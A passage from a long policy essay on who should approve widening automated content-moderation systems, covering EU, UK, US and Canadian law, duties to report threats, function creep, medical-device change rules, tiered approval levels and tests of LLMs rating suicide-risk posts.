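Article 34 is the most important of these before a launch. It requires a company to assess risks again before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks it has identified. The company must consider the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression, privacy and people's physical and mental well-being. A proper assessment of a terrorism filter would therefore cover the propaganda it misses and the evidence it deletes.

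The act doesn't define "critical", and the company makes the first judgment. It could hardly describe letting software ban people for terrorism as a minor change. But if it only gave its reviewers less time per case, it might argue that it had added no functionality, although the effect could be much the same.

No regulator has to approve the assessment. The company must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. It must also publish the results within three months of receiving its yearly audit report. By then, the new system may have been running for a year.

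Article 41 also requires the company's management body, usually its board, to approve the company's policies for managing these risks at least once a year. The head of compliance reports directly to the board, can warn it about a risk, and can't be dismissed without its agreement, which is useful protection when the news is bad. But the head of compliance can't stop a launch, and the board approves general policies rather than each change to a moderation system.

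The rule on error rates is stricter than current practice suggests. Article 15 requires a company to specify the precise purposes of its automated tools and indicate how accurately they fulfil them. On a natural reading, a company that uses one model to moderate both insults and suicide content should report its accuracy for each. Meta breaks down its overturn rate by language, as the largest services must, but not by type of content.

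Article 20 lets software make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. So in the EU, Meta can't have one model remove an airstrike video and another reject the appeal without human supervision. But "supervise" is a weak word, and a company might claim to comply by having one employee oversee thousands of automated decisions a day. That employee would catch few mistakes. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right to complain covers threats that the software missed but a user reported.

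Enforcing these rights takes time. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that users couldn't explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promise of a text box and up to three attachments legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to comply.

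Under the DSA, the duty to give reasons and the right to complain apply to removals, demotions, bans and lost payments. They do not apply when a platform refers a user's post to the police, though the referral may lead to a police visit.

### The EU's duty to report threats to life

Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime against someone's life or safety. The service only has to suspect that such a crime is likely. OpenAI's test is considerably stricter because it requires an imminent and credible risk. Suicide is generally not a crime, so a message from someone who wants to die usually creates no duty under this article.

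It isn't clear when a company "becomes aware" of content that only its software has processed. If a high score counts as awareness, companies might have to send police thousands of false alarms for each real danger. If only human review counts, a company that replaces its reviewers with software would have to report fewer threats. Counting only human review is more workable, but regulators would then need to watch for companies that avoid human review to escape reporting. According to the act's recitals, the act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

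In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large platforms, according to its *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so around the end of December. OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT's risks and pay for audits. But Article 18 applies only to hosting services, and the designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is also one of those. It may be, because OpenAI stores chats that users write.

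Other large companies already include chatbots in their assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google's 2026 assessment added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm. Scott and Jahangir also describe the limits of an audit. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but the site still refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

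### One-hour orders for terrorist content

Terrorist content has its own EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021). A national authority can order a hosting service to remove specific material within one hour. A company that has never received an order gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in emergencies. A company that persistently misses the deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

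The one-hour limit is a weak reason to automate, because the authority has already found the content and must explain why it is terrorist. To meet the limit, the company needs someone on call at night more than it needs a classifier. The regulation also states that it creates no obligation to use automated tools.

If a company uses automated tools, it may have to provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification". This rule binds only services that a national authority has formally found to be "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final removal orders within a year, though it would be a good rule for all automated removal of such content. By the end of 2023 no authority had made such a finding, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Ireland's media regulator made findings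 about TikTok, X and Meta in November 2024.

The duty to preserve evidence is similarly limited. The final regulation requires companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months, as the draft had suggested, but only if they removed it under an order or under the measures required of an exposed service. A platform that deletes a war video purely under its own rules has no such duty.

The regulation excludes material shared for journalism, research, art or education, and requires an assessment of the true reason why it was shared. A company that relies only on hash matches therefore can't know whether a file is legally terrorist content.

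The regulation also required the Commission to evaluate it by June 2024, but the evaluation is dated 26 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* reports its main figures. From July 2023 to October 2026, national authorities issued more than 3,400 removal orders and sent almost 190,000 requests for voluntary removal. As of April 2025, companies had taken down the content in 92% of cases where they received an order. That percentage doesn't show how often they met the one-hour deadline.

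Binding orders have the strongest safeguards but cover a tiny part of what platforms remove. For each order, authorities sent about 56 requests that the company could refuse. The right to challenge an order in court doesn't help someone whose post a platform removed after a request. Platforms remove far more posts under their own rules than authorities ask them to. Facebook alone took down more than 511,000 posts in the EU in half a year under its rules on terrorists and other dangerous groups.

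In a January 2026 report on the regulation's effects, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned that unclear rules could lead platforms to remove too much content. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny, according to the German article *EU setzt auf Künstliche Intelligenz gegen Terror*. GIFCT's early hash list had the same imbalance.

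The European Commission has said it will consider revising the regulation in light of the evaluation. It also wants Europol, the EU's police agency, to build its own hash database alongside GIFCT's. The state would then decide what goes into Europol's database, which BSR had advised against for GIFCT's. An outside check on the entries would therefore matter even more.

The regulation has its own reporting duty for terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life. It covers only material available to the public, so it does not apply to private messages or conversations with a chatbot.

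### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is clearer about timing. A service must carry out a new assessment of the risk from illegal content before it makes any significant change to its design or operation. This applies to every user-to-user service under the act, including small ones. Ofcom's guidance treats a change as likely to be significant if it affects how well existing safety measures work, so giving software a reviewer's job should usually qualify. MPs asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks of its job cuts, which the act may well have required it to do.

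The assessment deals mainly with illegal content that users might encounter, not with lawful content that the new system might remove. Companies must separately pay particular regard to free expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. According to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services*, Ofcom's July 2026 proposals would also require the largest services to publish assessments of how their safety measures affect expression and privacy. With limited exceptions, these services would have to notify a recognised news publisher and let it respond before acting against its content. The notice requirement would cover a newspaper's airstrike video, but probably not the same video on a witness's own account.

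Ofcom's codes recommend that every provider name a person who answers to its most senior governing body for compliance with the duties on illegal content and complaints. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the act, though it may meet its duties through other measures. Naming someone makes it harder for a company to blame a failure on a single moderator, but the named person doesn't have to approve each change.

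Since December 2025, encouraging serious self-harm has been a priority offence in Britain, which means companies must act against it proactively. Ofcom grouped it with encouraging suicide, and companies now give the two one overall risk rating, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom Adds Two New Priority Offences Under The Online Safety Act*. Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026) reports that Microsoft and LinkedIn were among the companies that said this would make assessments clearer. The law is aimed at people who encourage others to hurt themselves, but a company that builds one detector for "suicide and self-harm" could easily also flag the people it is supposed to protect.

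In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that certain services use hash-matching to find terrorist content, and that some services assess whether sufficiently accurate tools existed to detect content that encourages suicide. The consultation led to a formal statement, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025). On 16 November 2026 the government laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, with a new code on proactive technologies. The online safety minister, Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, named terrorism among the harms the package addresses. But the automated detection duties listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* all concern child sexual abuse material.

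Ofcom now wants to go beyond asking platforms to consider whether automated tools are suitable, and may direct certain services to use specific technologies. It plans to consult on this in 2027. The November measures still need Parliament's approval and should take effect from early 2027, so none of the 2025 proposals on terrorist or suicide content is in force yet.

The clear advantage of directing companies to use a particular tool is that Ofcom could test it once and publish the results. But a tool that mistakes recovery stories for encouragement would then make that mistake on every service, much as a wrong hash does.

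### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies often say that their software only advises and a person decides, so whether Article 22 applies can depend on whether that is true. A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, specifically authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

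The leading case concerns credit scores. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to explain the details of its calculation and argued that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the person would otherwise have no effective protection, since the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

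The same reasoning applies to some moderation systems. Suppose a European school buys monitoring software and sends a student for psychiatric assessment whenever the software gives the student a score above 0.9. The vendor could say the school decided, and the school could say it relied on the vendor. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor's score would probably count as the decision. If a counselor instead read each message, talked to the student and often disagreed with the software, the score probably wouldn't.

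The same test can apply within a single company. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A moderation company would have the same problem if its reviewers approved 99% of bans after a few seconds each. A high approval rate alone proves little, because the software may be right. The company should therefore be able to show cases in which reviewers had enough information to disagree and did.

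A hidden comment is probably not significant enough for Article 22. A ban may be, especially for someone who earns a living through the account, and sending police to someone's home surely is. The rule is stricter for suicide, because a judgment that someone is suicidal involves health data. Software alone can make a significant decision based on that judgment only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An automatic police referral without either would be very hard to defend.

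The GDPR also requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before processing data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the company can't reduce that risk enough, it must consult the regulator before it begins. This is the closest thing to outside approval in these laws, and it helps explain how the Irish regulator could hold up Facebook's suicide detection. Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22 but kept tighter limits for sensitive data.

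### The United States and Canada

US federal law requires very little moderation. Companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but they don't have to search for it. They also have 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. Congress has set no comparable general duty for content involving terrorism, violent threats or suicide.

Federal privacy law allows a company to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. In 2015 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed a duty to report terrorist activity, but their bill never became law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided an ISIS attack merely by letting the group use their services and failing to stop it. Another federal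 law, Section 230, generally protects companies that remove content in good faith, even by mistake.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, goes further for "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

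The law doesn't require operators to alert a parent or the police, but from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they directed users to crisis services. Like Facebook's count of welfare checks, this number won't measure how often the system was right. It's debatable which general assistants count as companions, since many people use ChatGPT as a companion and many others use it only for work.

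Canadian law already allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The federal privacy act lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, if they are alive. This safeguard helps people find out about mistaken reports, but telling a dangerous person too early could put others at risk.

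After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to make reporting compulsory. An earlier online harms bill, C-63, had lapsed in January 2025. It covered social media but excluded private messages, so it probably wouldn't have applied to conversations with a chatbot. A new law would have to specify which threats must be reported and whether the duty begins when software flags a chat or when a person reads it.

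### Should companies have to report threats?

The argument for a legal duty is that a company shouldn't be free to weigh a stranger's life against its own reputation or costs. A common rule would also stop companies from tightening or loosening their criteria after each scandal. The EU already has such a duty, so it is hard to argue that one is unworkable in principle.

The main danger is excessive reporting. Suppose a company expects to lose $1,000,000 if it fails to report a real attacker, and spends $50 of staff time on a needless report. To minimize its costs, it should report anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying out an attack. That calculation leaves out the harm to a family frightened by a needless report. A law that punishes missed reports but not careless ones would therefore push companies to report people whose risk is far below any threshold that makes sense for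 the public.

A duty that applies only to what a company knows about could also encourage it to look less. But if the US government requires companies to search, courts may treat them as its agents. The search might then violate the Fourth Amendment, and prosecutors could be unable to use the evidence.

Experience with psychotherapists suggests that a duty to warn can plausibly do harm. California's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), and other states adopted similar rules at different times. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared these rules and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one statistical study, and its findings may not apply to chatbots.

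These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty. *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a Supreme Court of Canada case about a psychiatrist who learned of a defendant's plans to kill, offers a good model. The court allowed an exception to lawyer-client privilege if there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the likely harm is death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. A law could require companies to report when a trained reviewer finds that all three conditions are met, and protect companies that reasonably decide not to report. It should also penalise reckless reports. Such a law would still miss attackers who never name a target, but it wouldn't send the police large numbers of stories and jokes.

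### Giving a harassment filter the power to ban for terrorism

Suppose a platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU, and many more in Britain, has a filter that hides insults. The company now lets the filter ban accounts for promoting terrorism. This change adds a new kind of content and a much stronger action, and removes human confirmation, so the company can't plausibly treat it as a minor update.

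| When | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess the risks under the DSA | The largest services, if the impact is likely to be critical |
| Before launch | Assess the impact under the GDPR | Any company, if the risk to people is high |
| Before launch | Find a GDPR exception for automated bans | Any company, if a ban significantly affects the user |
| Before launch | Assess the risk from illegal content in Britain | Any regulated service, if the change is significant |
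| By the launch | Describe the tool in the terms of service | Any online intermediary in the EU |
| At each ban | Give the user reasons and disclose the automation | Any hosting service in the EU |
| After a ban | Let qualified staff supervise the complaint | EU platforms except small firms |
| When it learns of a threat to life | Inform the authorities | Any hosting service in the EU |
| Months later | Publish error indicators | EU intermediaries except small firms |
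| Within the yearly cycle | Undergo an audit and publish the risk assessment | The largest services in the EU |

The filter must have human oversight and verification only if the platform has been formally found to be exposed to terrorist content. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them and assessing each case, including the user's intention where possible. A company can adopt a stricter one-strike rule in its terms, but it must enforce those terms proportionately and with regard to free expression. A filter that judges each message in isolation will have difficulty meeting that standard.

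A reporter banned for posting an airstrike clip would learn that software made the decision, and could complain through a system that involves qualified staff. These protections begin only after the ban and depend on the reporter using them. If the filter wrongly bans 5,000 people and one in ten complains, 4,500 remain banned even if every complaint succeeds.

None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for the filter or requires shadow running. The company could complete every required assessment, record that the filter had performed well on harassment, and launch it without testing it on terrorist content. A regulator might later find the assessment inadequate and fine the company. In the United States, federal law wouldn't require the company to write an assessment.

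## Who should approve an expansion

European and British laws require companies to assess the risks of a new moderation system, but mostly let them choose who approves its launch. In nearly all the cases so far, the organization that wanted the expansion also approved it.

| Expansion | Who decided | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's extremism classifier, 2017 | YouTube | People who relied on the footage had no formal part |
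| Facebook's suicide detection, 2017 | Facebook | Ireland's regulator questioned the EU version, and Facebook paused it |
| Monitoring software in schools | School districts, as buyers | Some state laws require reports to police |
| YouTube's removals without human review, 2020 | YouTube, in an emergency | YouTube announced the change publicly |
| GIFCT's wider hash database, 2021 | GIFCT and its member companies | Experts and rights groups gave advice |
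| TikTok's greater use of software, 2025–2026 | TikTok | MPs asked for evidence but could not refuse |
| OpenAI's looser referral test | OpenAI, approver not disclosed | Experts advised on the criteria |
| Meta's AI-first enforcement, 2026 | Meta, approver not disclosed | Meta promised consultation without a veto |

Meta describes the tests its models must pass but does not say who decides whether they have passed. O'Leary's letter explains how OpenAI changed its referral criteria but does not say who approved the change. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and lawyers who report to Kwon define the standards for referrals and also apply them to difficult cases. That at least identifies a responsible executive, but it means Kwon oversees both the people who write the standards and the people who apply them.

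### Five possible approvers

The times below are rough estimates for a decision on one change.

| Approver | What it knows | What it wants | Time needed | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The model, its scores and the traffic | To launch | Hours | Yes, but it would be rejecting its own work |
| Trust and safety department | The rules and the difficult cases | Less harm and a shorter queue | Days | Only if its head can overrule the product team |
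| Committee of legal, clinical and regional experts | What mistakes do to people | Sound decisions, and no blame for bad ones | Weeks | Usually not, since most committees only advise |
| Named executive or the board | The company's finances and legal risks | Growth without a scandal | Hours for an executive, weeks for a board | Yes |
| Outside body | Whatever the company shows it | What its mandate tells it to protect | Months | Only if a law or contract says so |

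The product team should write the proposal because it knows the most about the software, but it is the worst choice to approve it alone. A trust and safety department is a better choice if its head is senior enough, as at TikTok, where that person reports directly to the chief executive. But a department that has just lost half its reviewers may support automation even if it doubts the software, because it has no other way to clear the queue.

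A committee can supply knowledge that neither department has. A psychiatrist can explain what an unexpected police visit may do to someone in crisis, and a Syrian researcher may recognise a channel that documents war crimes. OpenAI and Meta both consult experts, but a company can launch a system against its advisers' advice. A sensible remedy is to give committee members a veto within their own field, so that a clinician could block a system that moderates suicide content but not a spam filter.

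When an executive signs the approval, regulators, courts and journalists have someone to question about the evidence. Boards are slower and know less about the detail, though they can refuse a chief executive who is in a hurry. EU law already gives boards some general duties, but it does not require them to approve each change.

Outside bodies are the most independent but usually the slowest, and a company can't wait months for a ruling on whether one user's threat is serious. Public authority is better used to set a general rule. Fortune reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for AI companies' reports to police. A public body would debate and set that threshold once, and the company would apply it to each case within the hour.

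### The argument for a separate approver

The case against letting a team approve its own expansion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An approval covers a particular use of a system.
2. Adding a severe category or a stronger action creates a new use.
3. People who gain from a launch tend to underrate its risks.
4. So someone who does not gain from the launch must approve the new use.

An approval covers a particular use, even now that one LLM can judge almost any subject. A model that understands insults, threats and suicide notes equally well still needs a separate approval for each, because a company launches a model together with a threshold and an action, and under the cost rule each action needs its own threshold. The model's general ability is good evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold is right.

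The second premise needs a limit, because if every edit to a policy counted as a new use, approvers would face hundreds of requests a week and soon sign them without reading them. A workable test is whether the worst likely mistake would be more serious, or harder to undo, after the change than before it. By that test, a first attempt to detect suicidal users is a new use, but a new spelling of an old insult is not. The premise should also cover removing the person who confirms decisions, which creates a new use even though the content and the action stay the same.

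The third premise has the weakest support. Former Meta staff have complained about box-checking, and Tim Marple about OpenAI policing itself, but these are informed opinions about two companies and don't show that the problem is general. A company also has some reason to be careful, because a bad launch exposes it to lawsuits and damages its reputation.

OpenAI's internal dispute complicates the premise further. The employees who wanted more referrals were investigators with no obvious financial stake, but they had read frightening conversations that may have made them more willing to accept false alarms. The lawyers who resisted had their own reasons. So the premise should be broader and more modest: anyone with a strong reason to want a particular answer shouldn't be the only one to decide. This is enough to support the conclusion without accusing anyone of bad faith.

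A separate approver has good reason to keep refusing an expansion if the public will blame them for a harmful launch but never for deaths during a delay. The approver should therefore have to write down the harm that waiting is likely to cause, and answer for that estimate too.

### When waiting costs lives

Delay is the most serious objection to separate approval. Suppose a new tool for ranking suicidal posts would save two lives a month if it works, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. The fault would push real cases down the queue and cause four more deaths a month for a year before anyone noticed. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes a review would find the fault.

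A one-month review would lose an expected 1.8 lives, because there is a 90% chance that it delays a working tool. It would save an expected 4.8 lives by removing a 10% chance of losing 48, so it is clearly worthwhile. A six-month review would lose an expected 10.8 lives and save the same 4.8, so it would do more harm than good. With these figures, a review is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.7 months.

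Approvers of severe-content systems therefore need deadlines. The company can also reduce the harm from delay by launching a milder version while it waits for approval. If it wants software to contact emergency services, it can start by having the software alert a reviewer, so that the delay loses only any extra benefit of the stronger action.

In some emergencies, such as the Christchurch attack, even a week is too long to wait for approval. A named executive should then be able to approve an expansion within hours, provided the approval is narrow and expires. It might cover footage of one attack for 14 days. The system would then return to its old scope automatically unless the ordinary approver reviewed a sample of the emergency decisions and agreed to continue.

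GIFCT's exception for Christchurch became a standing procedure within weeks, two years before the main public consultation. With an expiry date, GIFCT would have had to hold that discussion much sooner, and its response would have been no slower. With a similar date on its 2020 change, YouTube would have had to decide whether to keep the change once it saw that half of appeals were succeeding.

Letting emergency approvals expire has two weaknesses. A company may keep renewing an approval until it is effectively permanent, so the rules should allow at most one renewal. Expiry also can't undo a police visit that happened under the approval, so emergency approval shouldn't cover automatic referrals.

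### How small changes escape approval

Even a strict rule about new uses fails if nobody notices that a new use has begun. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar, studied this problem as "function creep", defined in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The "proper activity" is the job people understood the system to have. On this account, function creep differs from ordinary innovation because the change is qualitative, and people will struggle to contest it if they haven't noticed it.

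A filter for insults might expand in small steps over a year. In January it starts to label threats for reviewers, in March it hides the worst ones, and by June it suspends the people who post them. In September the company gives reviewers less time for each case, and in November it lets the filter send the highest-scoring cases to police without human review. A manager who compares each version with the last sees a modest improvement every time. The manager would have to compare the November version with the one from the previous December to see that software built to hide insults can now cause police to visit someone's home.

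A limit on the size of each change doesn't solve this. If a team may make any change that raises the expected harm by up to 20%, ten such changes can multiply it by about 6.2.

The problem is worse because expansion is technically easy. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut*, which argues that, to a statistician, tracking terrorists is almost no step from targeted marketing. The methods are the same, and data collected for one purpose is easy to use for another. A team that already scores every message for insults would find it similarly easy to score each one for extremism.

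An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that Koops's definition makes function creep look like an exception. It argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. If creep were only an occasional accident, a company could rely on alert employees to report it, but if it is normal, the company needs fixed triggers that send a change to an approver whether or not anyone is worried. It is easy to give an LLM a new subject, which favours the essay's view.

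### Rules for changing a medical device

US medical device regulation offers a working model for those triggers. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k) notice to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for clearance. It can then make minor changes itself, but it needs a new clearance for a major change in the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

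The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* gives examples that apply well to moderation. Adding a patient population may require a new notice, and extending a harassment filter to suicidal users should similarly require a new approval. Selling a prescription device over the counter, or changing a control that prevents significant harm, may also require a new notice. Removing the reviewer from a suicide system resembles both changes, because a professional no longer checks the system's output before it affects a person.

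The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) offers a direct remedy for function creep. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the result with the version the agency last cleared, and it must file a new notice once the changes together are significant enough to require one. The document leaves software to a companion guide, but the principle suits software well. For the insult filter, it would mean comparing the November version with the approved version, which only hid insults.

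Under the same guidance, a manufacturer probably needs a new clearance even if it intends the change to make the device significantly safer. This would surprise many software teams, who tend to treat "the new model makes fewer mistakes" as a reason to skip review, but someone should check that claim even when the claimed improvement is large.

Reviewing every update would be too slow for software that changes weekly, so the FDA lets manufacturers ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer uses the plan to describe each change it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test that change, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The plan must include the test criteria before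 the work begins.

In one FDA example, a manufacturer makes software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, as long as its sensitivity and specificity (how well it recognises diseased and healthy tissue) stay above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without asking again. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover that change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer must submit the modified device for review. A faster version that missed the accuracy target would also fall outside the plan.

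A plan can't change the device's intended use. FDA official Jessica Paulsen said some companies "shoot for the moon" and try this anyway, and she advised against it, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Companies can't easily rewrite a plan to escape its limits either, because most changes to it need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance.

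A platform could use the same method for a terrorism filter that sends videos to reviewers. Its plan might let staff add the names of new groups every day and retrain the model every month, as long as each version passed agreed tests on propaganda, news and war footage. The plan would not let them replace the reviewers with automatic bans. This would let engineers keep up with extremists' slogans, which change far more often than a company needs to change its penalties.

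The comparison with medicine fails in several places. In a 510(k), a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That would be the wrong standard here. A company could present a suicide detector as equivalent to its harassment filter because both score text, which would hide the important differences between them. A moderation plan will also rest on weaker tests, because platforms rarely learn whether a user was in danger.

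Narrowing a system's job can also be more dangerous in content moderation than in medical devices. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that stops marketing a device for one of three cleared uses probably needs no new clearance. But when Meta stopped scanning as widely for violence and incitement in 2025, people who received threats lost some protection. A platform should therefore also need approval to withdraw detection of severe content.

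The largest difference is that moderation governs speech. A government agency that can refuse to approve a terrorism filter may also press for one that catches its critics. Requiring a public agency's approval is much easier to defend for police referrals, which already involve the state, than for decisions about which posts people may read. For decisions about posts, a regulator should check that the company followed a proper approval process but leave the content of the rules to the company.

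### Approval levels

The Canadian government already matches approval to the harm an automated decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers the federal government's own decisions about people and does not bind private companies. It sorts these decisions into four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent ones. As of April 2024, the two lower levels needed no special approval. The third needed approval from a department's deputy head, its most senior official, and the fourth from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A person had to make the final decision at the upper two levels.

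Officials find the level with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. They must also update the assessment when the system's scope changes. But the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive didn't properly cover why a department wanted to automate a decision, or whether the department would keep the system within set boundaries. An assessment can therefore measure a system's risk without covering whether the system should exist.

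Moderation could use four levels based on the gravity of a mistake and the action the software may take alone.

| Level | Worst likely result of the software's own mistake | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone loses a post or gets a short suspension | Product team and a trust and safety manager |
| 2 | Someone in danger waits longer for a reviewer | Head of trust and safety, with a relevant expert's consent |
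| 3 | Someone loses an account, an income or important evidence | Named executive outside the product team, with the expert committee's consent |
| 4 | Someone faces police, detention or violence | The board and an outside body that can refuse |

Every application should list all changes since the last approval, explain why the company needs automation, and state what the system may not do. If a change fits two levels, the higher one should apply. Approvers also need results for the particular category and action, not just an overall average.

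**A new list of insults** belongs at level 1. A manager who knows the language can approve it in a day, and users can contest mistakes. The list still needs a quick check for phrases that do more than insult. A message telling someone to kill themselves is abuse, but a victim may repeat the same words when asking for help. If the filter would hide that request, the company should remove the phrase from the list and review the phrase under the process for suicide content.

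**Ranking suicide posts for review** belongs at level 2 if people eventually read every post, because the ranking then affects only how long each post waits. A clinician should still have to agree to the ranking, since the wait could be fatal. If 5,000 posts arrive each day and reviewers can read only 500, the ranking also determines which 4,500 posts no one reads. The proposal should then move to level 3, and the executive who signs it should see how many posts will go unread.

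**Automatic bans for terrorism** belong at level 3 because a mistaken ban can end a journalist's livelihood or take a war archive offline. People who know the relevant region and language should be able to stop the launch. They could reasonably approve automatic bans for accounts that repeatedly upload known execution videos with messages of support, but refuse them for accounts that only share footage of armed groups. For uncertain cases, a good compromise is to hide the account immediately, preserve its contents, and let a reviewer decide whether to ban it.

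**Automatic police referral** belongs at level 4, and on present evidence both the board and the outside body should refuse it. No company in these cases has published figures showing how often its alerts lead police to someone in danger. Automation would also save very little staff time. If a trained employee spent two hours on the final check of each of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter, the work would take about 400 hours, less than one full-time job. A live-streamed suicide attempt leaves only minutes to respond, but a company can keep a reviewer on call for those cases, which is a far smaller burden than sending police to the wrong homes.

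In countries where no outside body has the power to refuse an expansion, a company could give an independent panel that power by contract. Until it does, a person should make every referral.

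## Tests and limits before the scope widens

An approver who sees only an average accuracy score can make little use of the power to refuse an expansion. The company should supply its evidence in the order below, because later steps generally cost more or expose more users, and faults are cheapest to fix early.

| Step | What the approver should see | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of use | The content, the languages, and the permitted and forbidden actions | Nobody can say what the software may not do |
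| Definitions | Written rules that specialists have checked | Specialists disagree about ordinary examples |
| Test sets | Results for each category and language | Too few real cases, or too many misses |
| Shadow running | Recorded decisions on live traffic | More flags than reviewers can read |
| Limited release | Results from a mild action or a single country | More harm than the company agreed to accept |
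| Way back | Stopping rules and a working older system | The company has dismissed the people it would need |

### Stating the new use and defining the terms

A good statement of use is short enough for an outsider to check. One might read: "The software ranks public posts in English and Portuguese that suggest a risk of suicide, and may show the author a helpline message. It must not hide the post, restrict the account or contact anyone. A reviewer reads every urgent post within 30 minutes." If the company wants to add referrals or drop the reviewer, it has to change the statement, so the approver will notice.

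The definitions need as much care, because "risk of suicide" covers both a vague wish not to exist and a plan to die tonight. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist sorted them into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers converted scores from OpenAI's moderation tool into the same levels. The tool put 69 of the 123 third-level posts and 21 of the 54 second-level posts in the top level. A company that tied emergency action to the top level would have raised many needless alarms.

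General LLMs given the psychiatrist's written definitions mostly judged severity better than the tool. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the same level as the psychiatrist for 59% of posts, compared with 50% for the tool under the better of two ways of converting its scores. The newer and more expensive Claude Fable 5 matched the psychiatrist on 52%, so an upgrade won't necessarily improve a particular task.

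The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the models' instructions, so the study partly measures how well a model can imitate one clinician. It also never ran the models without the definitions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using Bluesky's rules for all kinds of harmful content. Adding detailed rules to the label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved their overall scores by up to 25%.

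### How many real cases a test needs

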